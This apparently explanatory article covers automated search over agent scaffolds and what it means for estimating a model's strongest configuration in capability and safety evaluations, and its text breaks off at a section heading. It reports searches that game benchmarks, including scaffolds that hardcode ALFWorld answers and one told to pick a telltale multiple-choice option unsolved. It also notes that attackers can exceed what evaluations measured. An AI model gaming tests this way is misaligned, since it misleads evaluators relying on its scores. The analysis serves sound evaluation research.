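# Automated search over agent designs and the strongest configuration of an AI model

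## Models, scaffolds and capability tests

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, run a program or check a result by itself. Developers turn it into an agent, a system that works through a task over many steps, by adding software called a scaffold. The scaffold includes the prompts that describe the job, the tools the model can call, some form of memory, and the control code that connects them. Many papers from 2026 call it a harness. People have mostly written scaffolds by hand, but AI systems can now search for better ones.

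Anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities only ever observes it inside some scaffold. If a better scaffold exists, the model can do more than the test showed, and an automated search might be a way to find out how much more.

### What a scaffold does

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built agents at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and illustrated them in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* with a very small task, "summarize the file info.txt". The scaffold first sends the model a prompt with the goal and the kinds of action available. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and proposes a command, for instance one that prints the file. This proposal is only text until the scaffold parses it and runs the command on a virtual machine. The scaffold then appends the command and its output to the prompt. The model receives the longer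 prompt, which now includes the contents of the file, and writes the summary. The scaffold treats the summary as the final answer and stops.

Commercial coding agents run on the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each call to the model resends the whole conversation, and a single job can involve hundreds of calls. A model's context window limits the number of tokens (fragments of words) that one call can hold, so the scaffold has to trim long conversations. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold, while METR's simplest agent of 2023 dropped the earliest actions. The Codex loop ends when the model replies with a message without requesting another tool call, though most scaffolds also limit steps, time or tokens.

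Mundane details of a scaffold can decide whether a task succeeds. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the model Qwen3.8-27B in several coding scaffolds. One of them, OpenCode, does not continue a response that hits the limit on output length. On 445 scored tasks, 34 attempts ended that way, and 33 of those failed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hit its own limit in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue.

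### Why a test measures a configuration

A configuration is a model together with one scaffold, its tools and its run-time budget. Every score on an agent test belongs to a configuration. The bare model can't be given the info.txt task, because something has to run the command, and whatever runs it is a scaffold. Even sending the model one plain prompt with no tools uses a scaffold, though a very poor one. The adapter that connects a scaffold to the benchmark also affects the score. Liu and Han cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which a single scaffold went from 19.1% to 73.4% when a complete adapter replaced a minimal one.

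In capability elicitation, an evaluator tries to get the best performance a model can give on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques. They include prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several candidate answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI says such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

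METR's elicitation guidelines, published in March 2024, sort failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. "Spurious" failures have causes such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions, or a model submitting its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. The evaluator should fix these or count them as successes. "Real" failures have no obvious fix. METR includes among them cases where the scaffold is not sophisticated enough and finding the right tooling would take a lot of labour, so a "real" failure may still disappear in a better configuration.

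Elicitation is trial and error, so it needs two sets of tasks. A developer uses validation tasks to try out scaffolds and choose between them, and keeps held-out tasks, which play no part in that process, for the final measurement. Separate tasks are needed because the top score among many candidates partly reflects luck or quirks of the validation tasks. In its guidelines, METR calls the two sets "dev" and "test", and treats a much higher score on dev than on test as a warning sign of overfitting.

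### How much the scaffold changes the score

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds while holding the model and the questions fixed. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require web search, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace preregistered the hypotheses and tested five models with each scaffold on 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts per question. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. The first scaffold was ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that could send the answer back. The third had the model write a plan without using tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

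The Level 2 results below are in percent correct. Runs that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's API are counted as wrong, except in the figures in parentheses, which exclude them.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 70 (84) | 66 (82) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 62 (74) | 60 (71) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 43 (51) | 22 (24) |
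| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

The headline result is a 28-point gap for Opus, from 56% to 84%, with crashed runs excluded. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them is fairer to the model, but the fault occurred in conversations long enough for the software to have trimmed them. Those were probably harder questions than average, so the 84% may overstate its performance. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools (a web browser where the others had a search tool, and no text editor), so its column reflects the effects of both the loop and the tools.

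The other two scaffolds shared the same tools, yet their effects differed by model. Switching from the rater design to the plan-first design made almost no difference to Opus's score, lowered Haiku's by about 26 points with crashes excluded, and raised Gemini's by 11. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but on the harder questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds.

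METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether vendors' own agent products, which have far more engineering behind them, outperform the scaffolds that evaluators build. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that it completes half the time. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, which generates several possible actions at each step and executes the one that raters score highest. Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR resampled the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget, from 8 to 32 million, barely changed the result.

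METR gives reasons why the vendors' products might have underperformed. The products are mostly meant for interactive use, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by making offers to a user who wasn't there. METR also says its adaptation of both products was somewhat unpolished.

Liu and Han reached a similar result on a larger scale. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent on real software issues, then reran the same configurations unchanged, a control that most comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold flipped the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold, while changing the model flipped 26%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) similarly found that, across 642 coding tasks, three models and three scaffolds, the scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for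 the model and 32% for the task.

Yet there are large exceptions. Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below its rivals with one model and 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with another. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involve reproducing the results of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of them in CORE-Agent, the evaluators' own scaffold, and 95% in Codex, OpenAI's product. But Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent and 92% in Claude Code, so the vendor's product is not always better.

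The evaluators behind an earlier version of this benchmark first listed Opus 4.5 at 42% with the CORE-Agent scaffold. Then an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, submitted a scaffold that used Claude Code, which the leaderboard lists at 78%. Within days the evaluators announced that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Errors in the benchmark caused part of this gap. On the corrected tasks, Nadgir and colleagues found a much smaller gap for the same model, 82% against 90%.

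A model tends to score about the same on coding tasks in any mature scaffold that gives it a working command line. Large gaps appear when a scaffold mishandles a limit, offers different tools or leads a particular model to use a poor method. In CORE-Agent, for example, GPT-5.4 read its answers off rendered figures in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex, and models that used the figures as a fallback were right only about half the time. The small average effect of scaffolds is helpful for ranking models, but less reassuring for estimating the most a model can do, because one unusual pairing of model and scaffold can change that estimate.

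### Counting successes over several attempts

An agent may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, so scores need to state how many attempts they allow. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. Measuring it directly, with k attempts per task, gives noisy numbers. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore make a larger number of attempts n, count the successes c, and compute for each task

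$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over tasks. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures.

Suppose an agent tries a task five times and succeeds twice. Its pass@1 is 2/5, or 0.4. For pass@2, there are 10 ways to choose two attempts from the five, and both attempts failed in 3 of those pairs, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. This is the estimator of Chen and colleagues, which is unbiased. Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.4)² instead gives 0.64. This formula is too low on average because it allows the same attempt to be drawn twice.

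A model's pass@k score, the share of problems it solves in at least one of k attempts, can depend heavily on k. One model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. But pass@k assumes that something can recognise the correct answer among the k attempts, which is reasonable where automatic tests exist and doubtful elsewhere. The estimator also requires independent attempts, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its first failure before trying again.

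A score of zero calls for particular caution. If all five attempts fail, the formula gives zero for every k up to five, but an agent with a true success rate of one in ten would fail all five attempts 59% of the time.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and inability arguments

A lower bound on a model's capability states that the model can do at least this much. An upper bound states that no configuration in some stated class does more. In symbols, write P(s) for the success rate of a fixed model in configuration s, and S for the class of configurations under consideration. One good result in a configuration s₀ establishes that

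$$\max_{s \in S} P(s) \ge P(s_0),$$

up to sampling error and provided the agent did not cheat. An upper bound requires P(s) ≤ τ, for some threshold τ, in every configuration in S, including those nobody has built. A failed test removes one member of the class and leaves the rest open.

Safety decisions have often relied on the harder claim, in the form of inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it cannot do a specified dangerous thing. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes the standard version. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, works out how the model could cause unacceptable harm and designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. Evaluators then show that the model fails these tasks even after being trained to do them. The argument also requires that this training reliably brings out whatever ability the model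 has, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people it imitates. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers were then relying primarily on inability arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected other arguments to replace them once models cross dangerous thresholds.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR wrote in 2023 that their evaluations "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", because others could fine-tune the same model, write better scaffolds or build custom tools for it. METR repeated in its 2024 guidelines that it is difficult to set an upper bound on the results of "clever prompting and tooling". It asks evaluators only to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and says that ideally another team should later try to prove them wrong. An automated search could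 do this second task.

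## What "the strongest achievable configuration" means

The most a model can do has no definite value until someone specifies which scaffolds count. Under a careless definition, the value is 100% for every model, including a useless one.

### The definition

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, built a system in which a coding agent repeatedly writes and revises scaffolds, and they stated its goal as an optimisation problem. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, use the same objective. Let M be the solver, the fixed model that does the tasks, and H its scaffold. Draw a task x from a distribution of tasks 𝒳, run the model in the scaffold, and keep the full record τ of messages, tool calls and results. A scoring function r marks the record, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected score is

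$$J(M,H) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X},\ \tau \sim \pi_{M,H}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(\tau,x)\,],$$

where π is the distribution of records that the model and scaffold produce together. The strongest configuration of M is the one that reaches

$$J^*(M) = \max_{H \in \mathcal{H}} J(M,H)$$

over some class of scaffolds 𝓗. The model's weights stay fixed here, whereas *WHALE* (2026) alternates between training the model and searching for a scaffold.

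Each model needs its own search for this maximum because changing the scaffold can help one model and hurt another, as it did in Starace's comparison. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) reports that the same skill, a file of written instructions that an agent can load, helped frontier models but left weak ones unchanged or worse. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) partly explains the difference. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded at least one skill in 96% of its runs, while Qwen3-32B did so in 25% and then usually failed to follow what it had loaded.

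### Five things to state

Anyone who quotes a maximum has to state the class of scaffolds, the run-time budget, the tasks, who is searching, and the date.

Widening the class 𝓗 can raise the maximum but cannot lower it. *Self-Harness* (2026) keeps the class narrow by fixing the tools, the budget and the evaluator while changing other parts of the scaffold. Those changes raised the model GLM-5's score from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. At the other extreme, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) searches over programs, which can in principle express any agent.

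The budget needs care because compute is used at two stages. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) separates adaptation-time compute, which an attacker uses to improve the agent beforehand, from deployment-time compute, which goes into the attack itself. A different deployment budget can change which scaffold is best. Kim and colleagues took the candidates from one search and ran each 128 times on 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents. The candidate with the highest pass@1 did not have the highest pass@128. The deployment budget can also change which model scores higher. On LawBench, where the task is to predict criminal charges from a case description, GPT-OSS-20B in an optimised scaffold scored 16 points higher than the larger GPT-OSS-120B in a basic scaffold when each had one attempt. The larger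 model took the lead at eleven attempts, and at 64 it was ahead by 60% to 56%.

J is an average over tasks, so the best scaffold for one set of tasks may do worse than a plain one on another. Kim and colleagues tuned a scaffold on three classification datasets, and the search produced a rule that picks a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. The prompt for long lists of short labels permits several answers at once, which suits legal cases with more than one charge. The rule also selects that prompt for Banking77, a set of bank customers' requests that each have exactly one correct label. The model sometimes gave two labels, and the tuned scaffold's pass@64 was 11 points lower than the untuned scaffold's. Results also depend on the scoring function. Qwen3-32B ranked below the much smaller Qwen3-8B under exact matching, which counted the answer "Marcy Playground was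 formed first" as wrong because the reference was just the band's name. The order reversed under a scorer that accepted full sentences.

The effect of the searcher is clearest in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested various proposers, the models that write scaffolds. Each proposer built a scaffold for the same solver, GPT-5.4-mini, to answer 3,900 questions about what characters in a story believe or want. Each saw 195 labelled examples and could write any code.

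| Who wrote the scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini | Accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Nobody (a plain prompt) | 0.488 |
| Grok-0.1 | 0.563 |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 0.681 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low reasoning effort | 0.711 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest reasoning effort | 0.856 |
| GPT-5.5, mean of six runs | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.5, best run | 0.912 |
| Human researchers | 0.939 |

Lin and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested seven models as the proposer and found that the best and worst differed by at most 3.1 points on any of three benchmarks. The smallest proposer, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest average gain on one of them. The most likely explanation is the class of scaffolds. Their proposers could edit only skills and, on one benchmark, prompts and memories, so any improvement still depended on the solver using those edits well. The proposers of Qian and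 colleagues could write code that answers questions by itself, which gives a more capable proposer far more room to improve the results. The tasks also differed, and neither experiment separates their effect from that of the scaffolds.

The date matters because proposers improve while an old model's weights stay the same. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only after coding agents improved around early 2026. In 2024, Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write agents for GPT-3.5. An evaluator's claim that nobody can get more than a certain score out of a model may therefore be true when it is made and false a year later.

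### The best found, the best in the space and the best buildable

Which configuration is "achievable" depends on who is searching and when, but the formula for J* includes neither. It helps to distinguish three quantities.

The *best found* is the score of the scaffold that a search selected. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the selected scaffold as the one that scored highest on the search tasks, of all those the search evaluated. The *best in the space* is J*, the maximum of J over every scaffold the search could express. The *best buildable* is the highest score that a specified actor could reach by a given date, with that actor's money, skill, tools and access to other models. It is the maximum of J over 𝓡(a,t), the set of scaffolds that actor a could build by date t.

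Write 𝒞 for the candidates that a search tried and Ĥ for the one it selected. Then

$$J(M,\hat H) \;\le\; \max_{H \in \mathcal{C}} J(M,H) \;\le\; \max_{H \in \mathcal{H}} J(M,H).$$

The first inequality allows for the possibility that a search doesn't select the best scaffold it wrote. In 16 searches, Ding and colleagues also chose a scaffold by its score on separate validation tasks. On held-out tasks, this scaffold did better than the search's own selection in ten searches and worse in six, so a search often writes a better scaffold than the one it selects.

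The second inequality accounts for scaffolds the search never tried, and a typical run of Lee and colleagues' system evaluates only about 60. Nobody can measure this gap directly, but a better scaffold from elsewhere proves that it exists. In the table, the scaffold by human researchers beats the best automated run by 0.027. The proposers could have written that scaffold, since it is a program and they were free to write any program. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Lee and colleagues' search reached 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, while the leaderboard lists another scaffold, ForgeCode, at 81.8% with the same model. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the ForgeCode result from its public code, and they suspect that it relies on unpublished components. But they searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, which should have raised their own score.

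The best buildable has no fixed place in this chain because it can lie above or below the best in the space. It can be higher if an actor has tools that the search space left out, and lower if the actor lacks the time to explore most of the space. If the actor could have run the same search, the best buildable is at least as high as the best found. An inability argument about misuse needs an upper limit on the best buildable, but a search gives only the best found.

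### When any program counts as a scaffold

If 𝓗 contains every program, the best program's score is useless as a measure of the model. A program can store the benchmark's answers in a table and never call the model, which gives J*(M) = 1 for every M. It can call a conventional solver, such as a chess engine for chess problems. It can also forward each question to a stronger model N, which makes J*(M) at least as high as any score N can reach. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) similarly argues that unlimited prior knowledge lets developers of hand-built AI systems "buy" unbounded performance on a given task, which doesn't imply that the system can generalise.

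Searches do find such programs. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write scaffolds for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household chores in a text environment. The scaffold grew from 66 lines of code to 503. The final version had fixed recipes (to cool something, use the fridge) and a table of likely places for 47 kinds of object. It solved every search task without calling the model.

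Held-out tasks did not expose the problem. Ding and colleagues had kept several task types out of the search, and the ALFWorld scaffolds still scored close to perfect on them. They attribute this to "distillation of benchmark-specific knowledge from a stronger proposer". Opus 4.8 may well have known this familiar benchmark from its training and written down what it knew. In a similar case with GPT-5.4-mini, one scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7 answered all 3,900 questions in code and scored 0.879, a result that would have been the same with any other model in place of GPT-5.4-mini.

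Triviality is a less serious problem for the best buildable configuration. A program that prints the solution exists for any problem whose solution fits in a file, but nobody can write that program until somebody has solved the problem. For an actor with limited knowledge, building a table of answers therefore takes as much work as finding the answers. The problem is most serious for tasks whose solutions the proposer already knows or can look up, and well-known benchmarks contain many such tasks.

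Memory is a harder case, because there is no sharp line between legitimate reference material and a table of answers. Lee and colleagues gave their scaffolds a library of more than 500,000 solved mathematics problems and used automated search to find a way to retrieve from it. On 200 olympiad-level problems, the resulting scaffold raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five solvers. Ordinary keyword search over the same library gave 3.4 of those points, so the discovered retrieval method added only 1.3. Lee and colleagues also removed overlaps between the library and the test problems, since otherwise the score could have measured answer look-up.

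### Whose ability is it?

A gain may belong to the solver, the proposer or the tools, and evaluators could adopt various rules for dividing the credit.

The simplest rule is to require the proposer and the solver to be the same model. GPT-5.4-mini's score would then be the 0.681 it reached by scaffolding itself, not the 0.875 it reached with help from GPT-5.5. This rule excludes a stronger model's knowledge but still allows shortcuts. Ding and colleagues also tested a search with Opus 4.8 in both roles on LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option was a statement that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven, and this statement was always the right answer. The search added an instruction to choose it without solving the problem. The score rose by 48.6 points, and they attribute the whole gain to overfitting.

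*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) is an awkward case for the same-model rule. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote programs to play 16 one-player text games, revising them over up to 256 rounds based on feedback from the games. The finished programs choose every move without calling a model. Their average reward was 0.870, against 0.673 for Gemini-2.5-Flash playing directly and 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort (though GPT-5.2 won five of the games outright and the programs three). The search used no stronger model, so Gemini-2.5-Flash gets full credit under the rule. That seems right for a claim about what someone could achieve with this model and time to prepare, but it would be badly wrong for a claim about how well the model plays a game the first time.

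An evaluator who cares about the second claim could count only what the solver contributes at run time, for instance by swapping in a much weaker model and checking whether the score drops. This would disqualify the ALFWorld program and the all-code scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini. It would also disqualify the game-playing programs, even though Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote them. Ding and colleagues use a less strict version. They make the smallest edit that disables each shortcut they detect, then measure how much the score falls. Across five ALFWorld searches with the same proposer, 98% of the gain disappeared. The method misses shortcuts that the auditor doesn't recognise or can't separate from the rest of the scaffold, so it gives a minimum for the share of the gain due to shortcuts.

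Wei and colleagues bar outside knowledge and stronger models from the entire improvement process, partly because if outside information helped, it would be unclear whether the model contributed to the harm, which matters for liability. They acknowledge that later work might widen the threat model and separate the risk due to the model from the risk due to the external source. Their process still started from a scaffold that other researchers had built for hacking competitions. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) found that proposers made smaller gains when they started from stronger scaffolds, even after adjusting for the room left to improve, and that on Terminal-Bench the top-ranked proposer changed with the starting scaffold.

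An attacker need not obey these rules. Someone planning a cyberattack can use the strongest proposer available, copy published exploits into the scaffold's memory and call conventional hacking tools. The relevant measure for misuse is how much more this person can do with the model than without it. If a conventional program does all the work, withholding the model would prevent nothing. But a stronger model may be too expensive or too closely guarded to use for the whole attack, and it only has to write the scaffold once. A weaker model could then run that scaffold thousands of times, and an evaluation under the same-model rule would have understated what the weaker model could do.

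## Searching over agent programs and workflows

Automated scaffold search grew quickly in 2024, once models could program well enough to write agents for other models. Hu and colleagues divided every such method into three parts, much as researchers had done for the automated design of neural networks. The search space is the set of scaffolds the method can express, which is the class 𝓗 in the definition of J*. The search algorithm determines which scaffold to try next. The evaluation function scores each candidate, usually by its success rate on validation tasks, although it can also measure cost, speed or safety.

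A larger search space excludes fewer good scaffolds but gives the algorithm more candidates to search. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey, points out that testing candidates soon becomes too expensive if most of them are invalid or incoherent.

### What each search space can express

In a simple design for programming tasks, the solver writes code and the scaffold runs it against example tests. The scaffold prompts the solver for a fix only if a test fails.

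Prompt optimisers such as PromptBreeder and OPRO have a model reword the instructions, then keep the wordings that score well. They leave the rest of the scaffold unchanged, so they cannot add new steps to it. Such a search might produce an instruction to check the code carefully, but the tests would run only if the scaffold already ran them.

Other methods recombine ready-made modules. AgentSquare, a 2024 system, divides an agent into planning, reasoning, tool use and memory. It tries different modules for each of these four parts and has a model write new ones, but it doesn't change the division itself. It could produce the test-and-fix design if a person or the model wrote a module containing the whole loop.

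GPTSwarm represents an agent as a graph. Each node is a model call with its prompt, and each edge carries text from one node to another. GPTSwarm uses reinforcement learning to choose which nodes to connect. A graph can easily send a solution to a tester and the tester's report to a fixer, but it is harder to express that the fixer should run only if a test fails. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) note in *AFlow* that basic graphs need complex extensions before they can handle conditions or parallel steps naturally.

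Ordinary program code can express a condition with one "if" statement, which is the main argument for searching over programs, as both Hu's group and Zhang's do. Hu and colleagues add that models have seen a lot of code in training, so a proposer starts with expertise that it would lack in a custom graph notation. People can also read the resulting programs, and the proposer can build on existing libraries.

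*FlowBot* (2026) instead returns to a simpler design, a chain of model calls in which each passes its output to the next. An outer loop edits the chain and an inner loop retunes the individual calls after each edit, which would be much harder with arbitrary programs.

### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues built Meta Agent Search to demonstrate their idea. The proposer starts with a framework of fewer than 100 lines that formats prompts and sends them to the solver, so a new agent is a single function that takes in a task and returns an answer.

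The search begins with an archive of hand-designed agents. One is chain-of-thought, which asks the solver to reason before it answers. Another, self-consistency, generates several such answers and combines them. In each round, the proposer receives the whole archive, including the scores, and a request for an "interestingly new" agent. It writes its reasoning and the new agent's name and code.

The proposer then reviews its own design twice. The published prompts have it compare the design with the archive in one review, where it also looks for mistakes and can replace the design if the idea is not interesting enough. In the other review, it only corrects the code against a list of common errors, although the paper describes both reviews as checks for novelty.

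Next, the agent runs on the validation tasks. If it crashes, the proposer receives the error message and tries to repair the code, up to five times. The agent then enters the archive with its score, even if the score is poor, and the next round begins. The proposer reads the archive and chooses which earlier agent to build on, without using a formula.

The main demonstration used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues took 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for the final test from the easy public set, all with grids no larger than five by five. GPT-4 proposed the agents, which used GPT-3.5 to solve the puzzles. The search ran for 25 rounds, and each agent attempted every puzzle five times. Search and evaluation together cost about $500.

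The best discovered agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 8.0% for self-consistency, the best hand-designed agent. That is about 41 successes against 24 in 300 attempts each, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Part of the lead is probably luck, because Hu and colleagues ran all of the roughly 25 discovered agents on the test puzzles and picked the top ones by their test accuracy.

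The winning agent generates five candidate programs and keeps those that pass at least one of the example pairs. For each of these, it collects a "human-like" critique and the opinions of an efficiency expert, a readability expert and a simplicity expert, all played by the solver. It then refines the programs over three rounds, and a last call makes the final decision from the best three. This can take 41 model calls per puzzle, compared with one for chain-of-thought and five for self-consistency.

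Hu and colleagues credit the complex feedback mechanism for the gain, and they trace its parts to ideas that appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12. These ideas did not score well at first, so they argue for keeping weak designs in the archive. But to "avoid redundancy", the published code splits the combined feedback into separate words, deletes the repeats and joins the rest in arbitrary order. The solver therefore refines its program using a jumble of words. The expert opinions probably did little good in this form, and the gain seems more likely to come from filtering many candidates against the examples.

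The search did better on some ordinary benchmarks. Each run here lasted 30 rounds, used the same two models, usually had 128 validation and 800 test questions, and cost about $300. In the table below, the DROP column gives F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer, and the other columns give percent correct.

| Method | DROP (reading) | MGSM (mathematics) | MMLU (many subjects) | GPQA (science) |
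|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed agent | 65.8 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Prompt optimisation (OPRO) | 69.1 | 30.6 | 67.6 | 32.9 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Meta Agent Search, empty archive | 73.9 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 32.7 |

The gains of 13.6 points on DROP and 14.4 on MGSM are far larger than the error margins. On MMLU and GPQA the gains are under four points, about the size of the margins. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer those questions, and rearranging the calls to it can't supply that knowledge. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with these results.

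The bottom row comes from searches that began without any hand-designed agents. On mathematics, this produced a much better agent, which scored 67.5% against 53.4% for the normal search. Both searches could write any program the framework allowed, so the normal search could have found the better agent but didn't. Hu and colleagues suspect that the familiar designs in the archive made the proposer less likely to try more varied ones. They report only one result for each condition, so the difference may also be partly due to chance.

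### How AFlow searches

Two months later, Zhang and colleagues presented AFlow as a more efficient alternative. They objected that Meta Agent Search adds another complete program to the proposer's prompt every round, distinguished only by its position and score, so useful lessons become harder to find as the archive grows.

AFlow searches over workflows, which are scaffolds whose code sets the sequence of model calls in advance. In the Codex loop, by contrast, the model decides at each step what to do next. AFlow fixes the solver, the output format and the temperature, which controls how random the solver's output is. The proposer can change the prompts and the code that connects the calls. It can also use operators, which are ready-made pieces such as Review and Revise; Ensemble, which generates or compares several answers and picks one; and Programmer, which writes and runs Python. The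 Test operator runs a solution against example tests and prompts the model to correct it. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems that has no public tests, the operator uses the first of each problem's test cases.

Before the search starts, AFlow splits the data into 20% for validation and 80% for the final test. It runs a blank workflow five times on the validation set and keeps the problems whose scores vary most between runs. The search therefore concentrates on problems that the solver already sometimes gets right.

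AFlow adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that grows a tree of possible moves and puts more effort into promising branches. Each node in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow. A round starts by choosing a parent from the best workflows so far, with probability

$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{\exp(\alpha(s_i - s_{\max}))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\alpha(s_j - s_{\max}))}.$$

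Here n is the number of workflows in the pool, s_i is the score of workflow i, and s_max is the highest score. λ sets how much of the probability AFlow spreads evenly, and α sets how strongly the rest favours high scores. The main text gives λ as 0.2 and α as 0.4, but the pseudocode in the appendix swaps the two values.

In a log of one search on hard problems from the MATH benchmark, the three best workflows after 14 rounds scored 0.551, 0.538 and 0.531. With the values from the main text, the exponentials in the formula are 1, 0.995 and 0.992, which sum to 2.987. The top workflow's probability is then 0.2/3 + 0.8 × 1/2.987, or 33.5%. If the scores are entered as percentages instead, the exponentials become 1, 0.584 and 0.446, and the top workflow's probability rises to 46%.

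| Workflow | Score | Chance of selection, scores from 0 to 1 | Chance of selection, scores from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5 | 0.551 | 33.5% | 46% |
| Round 9 | 0.538 | 33.3% | 30% |
| Round 14 | 0.531 | 33.2% | 24% |

If scores run from 0 to 1, they barely affect the formula's result: even a perfect workflow next to two that score zero would have only a 41% chance of being chosen. If they run from 0 to 100, a workflow ten points ahead of two equal rivals would have an 84% chance. Zhang and colleagues log scores from 0 to 1 and mention no rescaling, so the choice is almost random if the paper is read literally. The value of α makes more sense for percentages, and their software may well convert the scores first, but the paper does not specify this. With percentages and the appendix's values, the workflow with the ten-point lead would have a 38% chance.

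The small pool of candidates limits how random the choice is. In the pseudocode, only the top three workflows are eligible. The main text adds the blank starting workflow so that the search can escape a dead end. Unlike in standard tree search, the formula doesn't include how often the search has already visited a branch, so the method is closer to repeatedly improving one of a few top workflows.

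Once AFlow has a parent, the proposer makes a single change to it, such as adding an operator or rewording a prompt. AFlow gives the proposer the parent's code, the changes already tried on that parent and whether they helped, and a log of wrong answers next to the expected ones. Meta Agent Search provides scores but no such logs, which Hu and colleagues name as something to improve. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation problems and averages the scores. It then records the change and its effect with the parent, a step called backpropagation, so that later attempts can use them. The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top three workflows stay the same for five rounds. Zhang and colleagues argue that the process converges on the best workflow under conditions that include a steady chance of finding improvements.

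In the MATH log, the blank workflow scored 48.7%. Adding the Programmer operator in round 2 raised this to 52.4%, an Ensemble in round 3 raised it to 52.8%, and a more detailed solution step in round 5 raised it to 55.1%. None of the next 14 rounds did better. Three workflows scored zero, most likely because their code did not run (AFlow's published steps include no repair loop).

Some of the recorded successes are tiny. The scores are consistent with five runs on each of 119 problems, in which case the improvement in round 3 was two more correct answers out of 595. The proposer also tried that change three times on the same parent, in nearly the same words, with scores of 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. AFlow recorded one attempt as a success and two as failures, and the proposer used that record for its next proposal.

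### What AFlow gained

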